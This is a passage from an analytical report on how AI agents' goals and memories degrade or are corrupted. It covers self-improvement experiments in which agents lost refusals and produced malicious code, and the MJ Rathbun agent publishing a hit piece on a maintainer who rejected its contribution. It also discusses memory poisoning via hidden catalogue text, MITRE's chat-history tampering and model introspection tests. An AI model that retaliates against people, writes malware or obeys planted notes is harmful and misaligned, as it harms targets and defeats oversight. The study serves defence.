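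Combining the attempts could account for most of this drop even if the model was no more willing to help. If the model refuses 36.3% of the time, independently on each attempt, it refuses all three times in only 4.8% of cases (0.363³). A combining step that chooses any working program over a refusal would therefore produce a refusal rate close to the observed 5.6%. Three attempts by the same model are unlikely to be fully independent, but the logs support this explanation. The combining step favoured more detailed answers, and in one case it chose a working malicious program over a harmless imitation that only printed text.

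### Repairs that recovered part of the loss

Shao and colleagues tried to reverse the damage with short instructions. They told agents to treat memories as references and decide independently, and they added an instruction to pay attention to safety to the workflow's combining step. The table gives the results.

| Part that changed | Measure | Before | After self-improvement | With the added instruction |
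|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent's memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Coding agent's memory | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory in the 40 constructed cases | Unsafe answers, on average | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

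Each instruction reversed about 20% to 38% of the change. Extra safety training helped one self-trained model even less, raising its rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training. Telling agents to assess outside software before using it produced the largest gain. Refusals of malicious projects rose from 7.28% to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.70% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The instruction might also make agents reject harmless projects, and a complete evaluation would need to count those rejections.

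For deployed systems, Shao and colleagues recommend recording every self-modification in a log that nobody can alter, testing each new version before it runs, and keeping earlier versions so that changes can be reversed. Any attempt to change a basic goal or safety constraint should go to a human. The tests need a fixed baseline because a model can decline gradually. If every update lowers the refusal rate by 0.2 percentage points, comparing each version with the previous one will probably miss the change, but after 100 updates the rate will have fallen by 20 points. Comparing each version with the original would show the decline much sooner.

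Shao and colleagues didn't test for some harms, such as wasted resources and growing social bias, and they call for larger tests in realistic settings. They suggest three underlying causes: safety training that erodes easily, too much trust in past experience and outside material, and a tendency to focus on completing the task. The experiments don't distinguish between these hypotheses.

### MJ Rathbun's personality file

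In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes him explaining that matplotlib requires every new contribution to involve a human who understands the changes. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that the agent later apologised.

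The agent MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, the same software as Summer Yue's email agent. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file, SOUL.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session and can edit. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces a later post by Shambaugh that includes MJ Rathbun's file. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, support free speech and not "stand down" when it was right. It prohibited obnoxious behaviour and leaks of private information, but permitted everything else. The last line read: "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it."

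Nobody has established who wrote which lines. The evidence is as follows:

- Two lines contain mistakes that suggest a human author: "Your a scientific programming God!" and a line on free speech that misspells "amendment".
- Many other lines resemble AI writing, and OpenClaw's default file already invites the agent to edit it.
- The agent's anonymous operator claims not to know when the lines about free speech and not standing down appeared or changed.
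- The agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and might have picked up ideas there.
- The agent wrote of the file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

The agent's statement has little value as evidence because the agent started each session with only its files for memory. It is especially hard to tell who wrote the free-speech line. The spelling suggests a human author, but the operator can't say when the line appeared. The file also included an instruction to inform the user of any edits, but an agent that can edit the file can remove that instruction.

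How independently the agent acted is also uncertain. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh found that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours into that period. The operator denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand, and described giving very brief guidance, such as "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh estimated a 75% probability that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. These are one person's estimates, and he was the target of the post.

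If the operator wrote the combative lines, the agent was following the personality it was given. The operator chose badly, but the file wasn't corrupted. If the agent added the lines, whether they count as corruption depends on how much the operator meant to allow by leaving in the invitation to edit the file. A record of who made each change would show who wrote them. Shambaugh asked for one before the operator came forward, but the operator's account, as he reproduces it, doesn't include one.

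### Whether the experiments contradict the theory

The theorem about realistic agents doesn't apply to the agents Shao and colleagues tested, so their results don't refute it. A realistic agent correctly predicts what a change will do and evaluates it by its present goal. In Absolute-Zero, a training procedure adjusted the weights, and in the workflow experiment, a search program selected the workflow that solved the most coding problems. Neither procedure checked whether the system would still refuse harmful requests.

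The ignorant agent is a closer match, since it may damage itself by not considering the effects of a change. The experiment with malicious software supports this comparison. When Shao and colleagues told agents to assess the software first, refusals rose about tenfold for one model and twenty-fivefold for another, so many of the earlier failures probably happened because the agents hadn't checked for danger. Even with this instruction, the agents accepted about 31% of the malicious projects.

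One could also argue that the workflow search preserved its goal, because it was optimising for higher coding scores and achieved them, and it never measured refusals to write malicious programs. This defence makes the theory very hard to test because, as *AI prediction case study 5* points out, any sequence of decisions can be explained as maximising some utility function, however obscure. A fair test would have to specify the agent's goal before the agent changes itself.

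For example, researchers could tell the refund agent to apply the 30-day limit, then offer it two notes to store. One would raise its ratings but lead it to ignore the limit, and the other would preserve the limit. The researchers would tell only some agents what each note would do. If only the uninformed agents chose the harmful note, they would have failed to predict the harm, which Omohundro's theory allows. If capable agents predicted the harm correctly and stored the note anyway, that would count against the theory. Shao and colleagues' experiments don't distinguish these possibilities.

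The gradual decline of the self-trained models also resembles the deterioration Tětek and colleagues describe, but it doesn't confirm their result. Their formula gives the most an agent could lose by choosing its successors slightly badly. The self-trained models didn't choose their successors, and a safety test score doesn't measure total value lost.

Omohundro's prediction is about sufficiently advanced systems, so later agents may still guard their goals as he describes. They would then protect bad goals as well as good ones. If MJ Rathbun had guarded its personality file, it would have kept the line about not standing down, whoever wrote it, and resisted the operator's belated advice to "act more professional". To correct such an agent, the operator would need to control the file from outside the agent, as Lenat did when he moved Eurisko's scoring code out of its reach.

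## How far the comparison with brain injury and memory disorders holds

Crowder and colleagues likened a SELF with corrupted information to a person with a head injury or Alzheimer's disease. *Cyber Security Within a Cognitive Architecture* offers this only as an analogy, but psychologists had by then spent more than two decades making a stricter comparison, in which they trained small neural networks, damaged them and compared the results with patients' behavior. Researchers have recently done the same with language models. The resemblance is closer for some disorders than for others, and for most it is more in symptoms than in causes.

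### A damaged reading network

Deep dyslexia is a reading disorder that can follow brain damage. Patients misread a word as one with a related meaning, such as RIVER as "ocean". Nearly all of them also make visual errors, such as SCANDAL as "sandals", and mixed errors, such as SHIRT as "skirt". Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, reproduced this combination by damaging a single network.

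*Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) describes how Hinton and Shallice's network worked. The network had 28 units for letters, 40 intermediate units and 68 units for features of meaning, such as "has legs". Another 60 "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units. After training the network on 40 short words from five categories, Hinton and Shallice removed random units or connections, or added noise to the weights. They then used cosine similarity to compare the pattern of meaning that each word produced with the 40 correct patterns. They counted an answer only if the best match scored above 0.8 and beat the next best by at least 0.05.

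A damaged network given CAT might output "cot" (a visual error), "dog" (an error of meaning), "rat" (both) or "mug" (neither). Damage at every site but one produced each of the first three kinds more often than chance. Plaut and Shallice explain this by attractors, stable patterns towards which the network's activity moves. The letters first produce a rough pattern of meaning, and the connections among the meaning and clean-up units then pull it towards the pattern for a word the network has learned. Damage distorts this pull, so the pattern for CAT may settle on that of a neighbouring word.

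The network also kept partial information. One kind of damage cut its correct answers to 40%, but in 91.7% of the trials where it gave no answer, the pattern was still closest to the right category, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

Some of the likeness depends on generous definitions. Two words counted as visually similar if they shared at least one letter, as 36% of the word pairs did. Hinton and Shallice also chose the features of meaning by hand. A few real patients make errors of meaning with hardly any visual errors. A single damaged network can also easily mislead. One lesion left 75% of food words intact but no more than 34% of the words in any other category, which looks like a selective deficit in a patient. The effect disappeared when Hinton and Shallice trained a second network from different random starting weights.

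Damage almost anywhere produced the same errors, so the errors don't show where the damage is. They may not show what kind of damage it is either. An earlier group had proposed that cutting connections in a model of word knowledge imitates semantic dementia, and that adding noise to its weights imitates a form of encephalitis that often impairs knowledge of living things more than knowledge of objects. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, tried to replicate this twice and succeeded once. With a different training set, cutting connections impaired the naming of man-made objects more than the naming of animals, so the error pattern that had been linked to a disease depended partly on the training examples.

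### Aphasia in language models

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain injury or disease. People with Broca's aphasia typically speak in halting, ungrammatical phrases but understand relatively well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense.

In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for counterparts of aphasia in OLMoE, a model whose layers each contain 64 small sub-networks, called experts, and use 8 of them for each token. They fine-tuned the model on transcripts from patients with each type of aphasia, ranked the experts by how much they contributed to that training, and disabled increasing numbers of them, starting with the highest-ranked. Scores on text versions of a standard clinical test fell in a more systematic, aphasia-like way than when the researchers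 disabled the same number of experts at random.

*Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) reports an earlier experiment on the same kind of model, in which damage spread across many experts produced speech resembling Broca's aphasia and more local damage produced speech resembling Wernicke's. In people, clinicians have traditionally linked each type of aphasia to a lesion in a particular brain region.

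Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, put the comparison with brain injury to a harder test. In five models with about 1 billion weights each, they set between a quarter and all of the weights in one component of one layer to zero. Another language model then labelled the symptoms in the damaged models' output and in 6,000 responses from AphasiaBank, a collection of transcripts from people with and without aphasia. Every symptom they looked for appeared in the damaged models, but in very different proportions from those in the human responses.

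| Symptom | AphasiaBank responses | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Wandering off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Both columns are somewhat diluted, since a sixth of the human responses came from healthy speakers and the model figures include some undamaged runs. The models also always chose the most likely next word, which encourages loops. But symptoms also combined differently in humans and models. In a smaller set of texts labelled by speech specialists, 50 of 306 human samples fitted the template for a classical syndrome, compared with none of the 255 model samples. Roll and colleagues conclude that human aphasia depends heavily on how the brain learns and processes language, and isn't simply what any damaged language system would produce.

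*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports much closer matches, because the researchers searched for them. They trained a classifier to distinguish healthy speech, several kinds of aphasia and "model scrambles", meaning garbled output unlike anything a patient would say. They then disabled a model's attention heads, the parts that relate words to one another, one at a time to find those whose removal looked most like the target disorder. Starting with those heads, they disabled more until the classifier gave the disorder a probability above 0.5, then restored any that weren't needed. This succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and target, compared with 2 to 10 for methods guided by statistics from patients' transcripts.

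Human experts agreed with the classifier's label for 90% of the answers, so the resemblance is real. But researchers found it by searching for it, much as an earlier search for bit flips kept only those that produced hostile text, and a stroke doesn't select its targets this way. The two studies are compatible if some combinations of parts in language models produce symptoms resembling aphasia when lost, but ordinary damage seldom hits those combinations.

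The same researchers also produced Wernicke-like speech without disabling anything. They averaged a model's internal activity while it read patients' transcripts, subtracted the average for healthy speakers, and added the difference to the model's activity as it wrote. One model, with its weights intact, then produced a fluent but irrelevant version of *Cinderella*. Such speech from a person gives a clinician good reason to suspect brain damage, but an engineer can't assume from similar output that any part of a model is broken.

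These experiments also test a narrower claim than the one Crowder and colleagues made, because aphasia and dyslexia are losses of skill. A corrupted goal can leave skills intact, as in the GPT-2 model that wrote fluent obscenity. A closer human parallel would be damage to the frontal lobes, after which some people speak and reason normally in tests but become impulsive or show poor judgement. The lesion experiments measured language, so they can't show whether that parallel holds.

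### Synapse loss and Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's disease gradually destroys memory and other mental abilities. Patients lose many synapses, the connections between neurons, while the remaining synapses grow larger. As a result, the total synaptic area holds steady at first and declines later. This area correlates strongly with how well patients think.

Horn, Ruppin and colleagues (1993), in *Neural network modeling of memory deterioration in Alzheimer's disease*, reproduced this balance in a network that stores each memory as a pattern of active neurons and recalls the whole pattern from an imperfect cue. Deleting connections weakens the signals each neuron receives. Horn and colleagues found that recall lasts much longer if the network multiplies every remaining weight by a common factor. If a fraction d of the connections has gone, the factor that keeps the average input constant is

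c = 1/(1 − d)

After a 40% loss, for example, each surviving connection must become about 1.67 times as strong.

A brain has no obvious way to measure its total loss and broadcast the right factor. Horn, Levy and Ruppin (1996), in *Neuronal-Based Synaptic Compensation*, therefore let each neuron i adjust its own factor in small steps:

cᵢ(new) = cᵢ + τcᵢ(1 − wᵢcᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the share of the neuron's connections that survive. The neuron estimates this share by comparing its input during recall with the healthy level. The speed of repair is set by τ (a rate here, not the record of experience). A neuron that has lost half its connections starts with c = 1 and w = 0.5. If τ is 0.1, the first step raises c to 1.05, and further steps bring it towards 2, where the bracket becomes zero and the adjustment stops.

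In simulations with 1,500 neurons, 75 memories and a closely related rule, the speed of repair had little effect when 40% of the connections were missing but a large effect at 80%. Horn and colleagues suggest that differences in repair speed could explain why some patients decline suddenly and others slowly. When they also let neurons die if their input became too weak, the network could lose its memories whether few or many neurons had died. This fits the observation that patients with similar mental decline can differ widely in how much their brains have shrunk.

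Repair could also do harm. In a related model, described in *Compensatory Mechanisms in an Attractor Neural Network Model of Schizophrenia*, Horn and Ruppin (1995) strengthened a network's internal connections to make up for weakened input. This preserved its memory but also made stored patterns appear unprompted. Rowan (2011) updated the Alzheimer's model and found that the network deteriorated rapidly when remote memories, which are easier to obtain, guided the compensation instead of recent ones. Both results suggest that SELF's intended protection, constantly refreshing its memory, could also damage it.

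These networks are deliberately simple models of Alzheimer's disease. Horn and colleagues say theirs can't determine whether synapse loss causes the other changes in patients' brains, such as protein plaques and tangles, or results from them. The comparison with AI systems has a more basic problem, because a deployed model doesn't normally lose connections as it ages. Its gradual losses have other causes, such as repeated summaries that drop rules and self-training that weakens refusals, and they occur while every part of the system still works.

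The order of loss can also differ. People in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease usually have more trouble remembering recent events than distant ones. In the compaction tests, one summariser was most likely to lose instructions from the start of a record and kept most of those near the end.

### Old memories lost, or new ones never formed

Catastrophic interference, which Crowder and colleagues wanted SELF to avoid, became widely known through a 1989 experiment by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen. They trained a network on sums involving adding one until it answered them correctly, then on sums involving adding two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts that the network lost the sums it had learned first. McCloskey and Cohen repeated the test in a form closer to an earlier experiment on human memory, and the network again forgot catastrophically,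 whereas people forget gradually.

The cause is that one set of weights stores everything. Take a network that multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. To answer 1 for item A, with inputs (1, 1), it learns the weights 0.5 and 0.5. It must then answer 0 for item B, with inputs (1, 0). Training on B alone reduces the first weight to 0 and leaves the second at 0.5, so the answer for A falls from 1 to 0.5. In general, learning B changes the answer for A by

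(t − y) × (a · b)/(b · b)

where a and b are the two sets of inputs, t is the correct answer for B and y is the network's answer before the new training. If the inputs don't overlap, a · b is zero and nothing is lost. The network also has room for both items, since weights of 0 and 1 answer both correctly, and it would find them if training alternated between A and B.

Later researchers found ways to reduce the problem. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes one, which is to train the network first on a large body of similar material. But *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) concludes that deep networks still almost completely lack the human ability to add new skills without damaging old ones. Catastrophic interference is therefore a poor match for a human memory disorder, because it occurs even in undamaged networks.

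Anterograde amnesia is nearly the reverse. Older memories largely survive, but new experiences leave no lasting memory. Henry Molaison, the best-known case, developed it in 1953 after surgeons removed tissue from both temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. He could hold a conversation and remembered much of his early life, but soon forgot new events and people.

A language model with fixed weights and a limited context window resembles the amnesic patient more than it does McCloskey and Cohen's network. Its weights keep what it learned in training, and it can use any text in the window, but it retains nothing of that text once it leaves the window. Summer Yue's agent probably lost an instruction this way while keeping its general skills. If a company fine-tunes the model on new material, the risk becomes catastrophic interference.

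The comparison with amnesia has limits. Some kinds of learning survived in Molaison, so he still improved at new motor tasks with practice even though he didn't remember practising, whereas practice doesn't change a fixed model's weights. Such a model also hasn't lost an ability to learn that it once had in use, since its designers chose to stop training it. Its context window can also hold the exact wording of a very long document, which no person's short-term memory can do.

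Notes can help both an amnesic patient and an AI agent, but they also expose both to forged notes. Someone who can't remember writing a note has to trust it, so a forgery is hard to detect from memory alone. The comparison helps explain memory poisoning because the weakness comes from losing an independent recollection, whether the reader is a person or a program.

### Confabulation

In confabulation, a patient reports false memories without meaning to deceive. It can accompany amnesia, as when a patient who has spent the week in hospital describes a business trip taken yesterday. The account is often plausible and detailed, and the patient usually believes it.

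Some researchers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" as the term for false statements by language models. A hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, whereas a model that invents a court case has produced a plausible account where it lacked information. Unlike "lie", "confabulation" also doesn't imply an intention to deceive.

Yue's agent may be an example, since it claimed to remember an instruction it had probably lost. A person who did this after a brain injury might well be confabulating.

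In a patient, however, confabulation is a symptom of a disorder, and other people with the same gap in their knowledge would say they didn't know. An undamaged model produces both true and false statements by the same process, predicting likely text. The word therefore describes the output well but does little to explain the cause. It also suggests sincere belief, which the output alone can't establish.

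### Copies and adversaries

Even where the symptoms match, treatment differs because an operator can restore a model from a saved copy within minutes, which no doctor can do for a brain. On this view, "Alzheimer's disease" is a misleading name for damage that restoring a saved copy would repair.

A defender of the comparison can reply that a backup helps only if someone knows that damage has occurred and when it began. If the update rule caused the damage, as with GPT-2's reversed reward, the damage will also return after the backup is restored. Copying also makes machines better subjects for studying damage. Hinton and Shallice repeated each type of lesion ten times and tested all 40 words each time, which nobody could do with a patient.

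The second difference is that an adversary can choose the damage. Strokes and degenerative diseases follow blood vessels and vulnerable cells, whereas an attacker can search for the few bits that weaken a safety constraint, or word a false memory to survive inspection. This objection is harder to answer, because doctors infer damage from typical symptoms, and that method fails when somebody has arranged the symptoms. Atkinson's argument that attackers can induce faults that also arise naturally supports part of the comparison, since knowing the natural faults would show where an attack might start, but it doesn't help anyone recognise an attack designed to leave the system looking healthy.

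### Clinical labels and attempts at classification

A clinical label can also suggest a cause that nobody has shown. *Machine Mirages* (2025) names machine failures after cognitive pathologies but argues that the machine failures arise from fundamentally different processes. It calls for mathematical definitions because loose analogies with human disorders encourage people to treat machines as human.

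Others have kept using clinical ideas while trying to answer this objection. *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (2018) draws on Atkinson and the standard American manual of mental disorders. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) catalogues neurosis-like behaviour that robots might develop as they learn, such as avoiding something long after the danger has passed. It stresses that these habits are left over from strategies that once worked and aren't signs of malfunction, which makes them closer to self-produced corruption than to an injury.

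*Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) defends the stronger claim that a language model might carry out the same kind of computation that underlies a mental disorder. The claim doesn't assume that the model has experiences or needs a body. To support it, the paper requires researchers to do more than match a model's words to a patient's. They must adapt a theory of the disorder to machines, find the corresponding computation inside the model, and show that it persists across situations and produces the problem behaviour.

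*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) divides the claim that an AI agent models a human disorder into three steps, each depending on the one before. Researchers must show that a particular history changed the agent, then that only a process shared with people explains the change, and finally that this shared process is the proposed one and not a rival. The last step needs an experiment for which competing theories predict different results.

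The comparison between compaction and amnesia passes the first step because the agent's history made a difference: in the re-creation of Yue's inbox, it deleted email only after compaction. The comparison fails the second step because the program had replaced the record with a summary, which explains the lost rule without assuming any process shared with people.

The comparison holds further for Hinton and Shallice's network. Comparing the damaged network with its undamaged state meets the first step, and attractors are at least a candidate for a process that brains share. One rival theory holds that deep dyslexia results from several separate injuries that happen to occur together. A single lesion to the network is enough to produce the main types of error, so several injuries aren't needed to explain them, though this doesn't prove that patients have only one.

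*M-CARE* (2026) classifies machine disorders by cause, which avoids much of the dispute. It compares classification by symptoms to how the seventeenth-century physician Thomas Sydenham grouped fevers by their timing. Malaria, typhoid and an infected heart can all cause intermittent fever, but they need different treatments. Across 20 case reports, *M-CARE* distinguishes "Shell" conditions, which better prompts may correct, from "Core" conditions, which may require retraining.

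The distinction would be useful for the refund agent, because a habit of granting late refunds could come from a false note or from its trained weights. Deleting the note would fix the habit only if the note caused it. But an investigator has to know the cause before using the classification. MJ Rathbun's combative lines could have come from its operator or from its own edits, and even a complete list of symptoms wouldn't show which.

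## Self-checking against accidents and defence against intruders

Engineers usually model accidental faults as random and independent, which lets them calculate how often a fault will escape a given check. An intruder chooses the fault, can try again after failing, and may also be able to change the check. The rate calculated for accidents is therefore a poor guide to how often an attack will escape the check.

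Engineers drew this distinction well before Crowder and colleagues applied it to SELF. The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues already includes it. *A Surety Engineering Framework to Reduce Cognitive Systems Risks* (Peercy, Shaneyfelt and colleagues, 2008), written for the American weapons laboratory Sandia, also treats reliability and security as separate tasks.

### Three copies and a majority vote

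A majority vote handles independent accidents well, as the earlier example of three copies of the refund shop's 30-day limit showed. If each copy has a 0.001 chance of containing an error, at least two are wrong in about 3 cases in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million for a single copy. The risk of a wrong result is lower still, because two copies damaged at random would rarely show the same wrong number.

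An intruder who can change two of the three copies will win the vote every time. The intruder could also alter the program that counts the votes. Keeping the copies on separate machines with separate passwords helps. If an intruder had an independent 1 in 10 chance of breaking into each machine, the chance of getting into at least two would be 2.8%. But the machines may share a security flaw, so that whoever gets into one can get into all of them, and the intruder can keep trying.

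Accidents can also have a shared cause. If 1% of the errors in each copy come from something that damages all three identically, such as a faulty software update, the vote will fail from this cause alone in 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, cases. That is more than three times the risk from independent errors. Redundancy works when whatever damages one copy does not damage the others, which is true of most accidents but few competent attacks.

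A check that relies on a record has the same problem. In *Manipulate User LLM Chat History*, MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that catalogues attack techniques, describes an intruder who has stolen a user's login tokens. The intruder edits or deletes messages in the user's chat history to hide lasting changes to the model's behaviour. Someone who later reads the history to find out when the model began to misbehave will find nothing wrong.

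### Checksums and authentication codes

A checksum takes up less space than a second copy. A very simple one adds up the codes a computer uses for each character. For "30 days", the sum is 564. If a faulty transfer changes the text to "300 days", the sum becomes 612, which doesn't match the stored 564. This simple version would not detect a change to "03 days", because the same characters in a different order have the same sum. Better checksums also depend on the order. A good 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a random change has roughly a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of going unnoticed.

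An intruder who changes the limit to 300 days can recalculate the checksum and store the new value, 612. An intruder who can't change the stored checksum can add spaces or harmless words to the file until its 32-bit checksum matches the old one. A computer can try 4.3 billion variations fairly quickly.

A keyed authentication code prevents this by making the number depend on a secret as well as on the text:

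t = MAC(K, m)

Here m is the message, K is the secret key and t is the code stored with the message. To check the file, a program that holds K recalculates t and compares the result with the stored code. Somebody without the key can change m but has no practical way to work out the matching t. If t has 128 bits, a guess has about a 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ chance of being right.

The protection depends on where the key is kept. If the refund agent can read K, anyone who takes control of the agent can use K to approve a forged policy. A digital signature avoids this by using two keys. The operator signs the policy with a private key kept on another machine, and the agent checks the signature with a public key that cannot produce new signatures. This suits a policy file because the agent has to read the file but never has to write it.

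An intruder can also restore an old file whose code is still valid. If the shop allowed refunds for 60 days last year, for example, an intruder could put that policy file back without knowing the key. To prevent this, the operator can include a version number in the signed text and record the latest number somewhere the intruder can't change it.

Deleting an entry from a log is another way around the codes, because the remaining entries all stay valid. The program that keeps the log can prevent this by making each code depend on the previous one:

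tᵢ = MAC(K, mᵢ, tᵢ₋₁)

If somebody removes entry 40, the code on entry 41 no longer matches. Removing the newest entries still leaves a valid, shorter chain, so another system must keep a copy of the latest code.

### False memories with valid codes

None of this protects the refund agent from the supplier's catalogue described earlier, whose hidden text led the agent to store a false note that the supervisor had waived the 30-day limit. The agent wrote the note through its normal channel, so the surrounding program would give it a valid code. Three weeks later, the program would check the code, find the note unaltered, and pass it to the agent.

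An authentication code shows that something with access to the key approved a text and that the text hasn't changed since. It can't show that the text is true or that its contents came from someone entitled to decide the matter. The shop had authorised the agent to write notes but had not authorised a supplier to change the refund policy, and the code tests only for the first authorisation.

Harmful lessons that an agent learns without an attacker get valid codes in the same way. For example, the agent itself wrote the note that associated unreasonable refunds with high ratings. Codes would not have stopped GPT-2's reversed reward either, because the researchers made the change themselves and would presumably have signed it.

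### Whether a model notices a change in its activations

An agent might still notice that something is wrong when codes can't detect a false memory. Researchers have tested a related ability by altering a model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next as the model processes text. These tests are among the most direct evidence on whether a language model can check its own state, though they don't involve false notes or altered weights.

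Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes experiments that Anthropic first reported in 2025. To obtain a pattern for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the pattern v to the activations h at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the injection. The prompt told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. To succeed, the model had to report an injection before mentioning the concept and then name the concept correctly.

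Claude Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", and the model denied noticing anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

These conditions were favourable to the model. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. Random patterns had to be much stronger than concepts before the model noticed any, and even then it noticed only 9 in 100. A hardware fault would come without warning and probably wouldn't resemble a familiar concept. An attacker could avoid patterns that the model tends to notice.

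Other researchers have reproduced the effect in models that anyone can download. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports tests on three versions of Google's Gemma 3 27B: the base model trained only to predict text, the version trained to act as an assistant, and a version of the assistant with its tendency to refuse requests removed.

| Version of Gemma | Noticed an injection | Noticed and named the concept | False alarms |
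|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.5–41.7% | Not compared here | 42.3% |
| Assistant | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Assistant without refusals | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The base model reported injections just as often when there were none (last column), so its reports carried no information, although it otherwise looks better than the assistant. Tests on another model, OLMo, traced the ability to detect injections to a stage of training in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

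The researchers suspect that assistants learn to deny having thoughts, which would explain why removing refusals helped so much. But if tampering is rare, most alarms from the assistant without refusals would be false, as with the scanners for poisoned documents. A small trained adjustment to the model did better, raising detection by 75 percentage points on concepts it hadn't trained on, without more false alarms. This was tested on only one kind of injected pattern, though, and nobody in these experiments was trying to evade the check.

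A model's answers may also leave out some of the changes it detects. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that signs of an injection appear in a model's middle layers and weaken before it produces an answer. An outside program that reads those layers might therefore catch more changes than asking the model would.

It is less clear what the models are detecting. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a Qwen model gave no false alarms in 30 control trials and a Llama model gave none in 50, but both often noticed an injection and then named the wrong concept. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models could tell an injection from an odd prompt. In some trials they injected a concept, and in others they left the activations alone and told the model it was obsessed with the concept.

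Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B appeared to detect injections when the only alternative was a normal trial, but they often called the odd prompts injections too. When Singh and colleagues added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may detect only that something is unusual, which does not show that they monitor their internal states.

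An alarm that means only "something is unusual" would still be of some use to the refund shop, because engineers could investigate an accident even if the model didn't know its cause. It is much less useful against an intruder, who can make a harmful change look ordinary or use odd prompts to set off so many alarms that the staff stop responding.

### Whether a model recognises its own words

An agent that cannot detect a change in its activations might still recognise that it did not write a passage in its own record. Researchers test this with prefills, text that they insert into a conversation as if the model had written it.

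A model might disown a harmful passage simply because it objects to the content, so Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used trivial preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings, then inserted text arguing for one side. The text appeared in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply.

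Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9–35% of inserted passages that opposed its preference, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned text it had written. With the most helpful prompting the researchers tried, it identified 95% of the passages inserted in its reasoning, but that prompting assumes somebody already suspects tampering. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post about this research by Africa, Souly and colleagues, reports that models rarely mention altered history spontaneously.

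Recognising a forgery did not reliably stop Opus 4.5 from following it. When the forged text came at the start of an answer, the model identified it but still followed it in 28% of trials. When the forged text was a complete earlier reply, the model returned to its own preference without noticing the tampering in 28% of trials. An operator who relied on the model's reports would miss the tampering in this second group.

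On longer tasks, the models seemed to rely partly on cues that have little to do with authorship. Wang and colleagues showed them records of software repairs, some by the same model and some by others. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a repair as their own if it had worked. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. The test software had left hidden formatting tags in some messages, and removing them substantially changed how often models disowned the text. An intruder who copied the usual formatting would therefore remove one of the clues the models used.

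Smaller models often accept forged text as their own. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) tested ten open models after an attack had made them give harmful answers they would otherwise have refused. When asked whether they had meant to give these answers, the models said yes for an average of 25.3% of them. The wording of the question also mattered. When asked instead whether anyone had tampered with the answer, three Qwen models almost always said no, whether or not anyone had.

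In another of Lindsey's experiments, the model accepted a forged word because he had also altered the evidence it used to judge the word. He made Claude Opus 4.1 answer a question with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. But if he had injected the pattern for bread into its activations before the word appeared, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it invented a reason for thinking of bread. Injecting a different concept, or injecting bread after the word had appeared, didn't have this effect.

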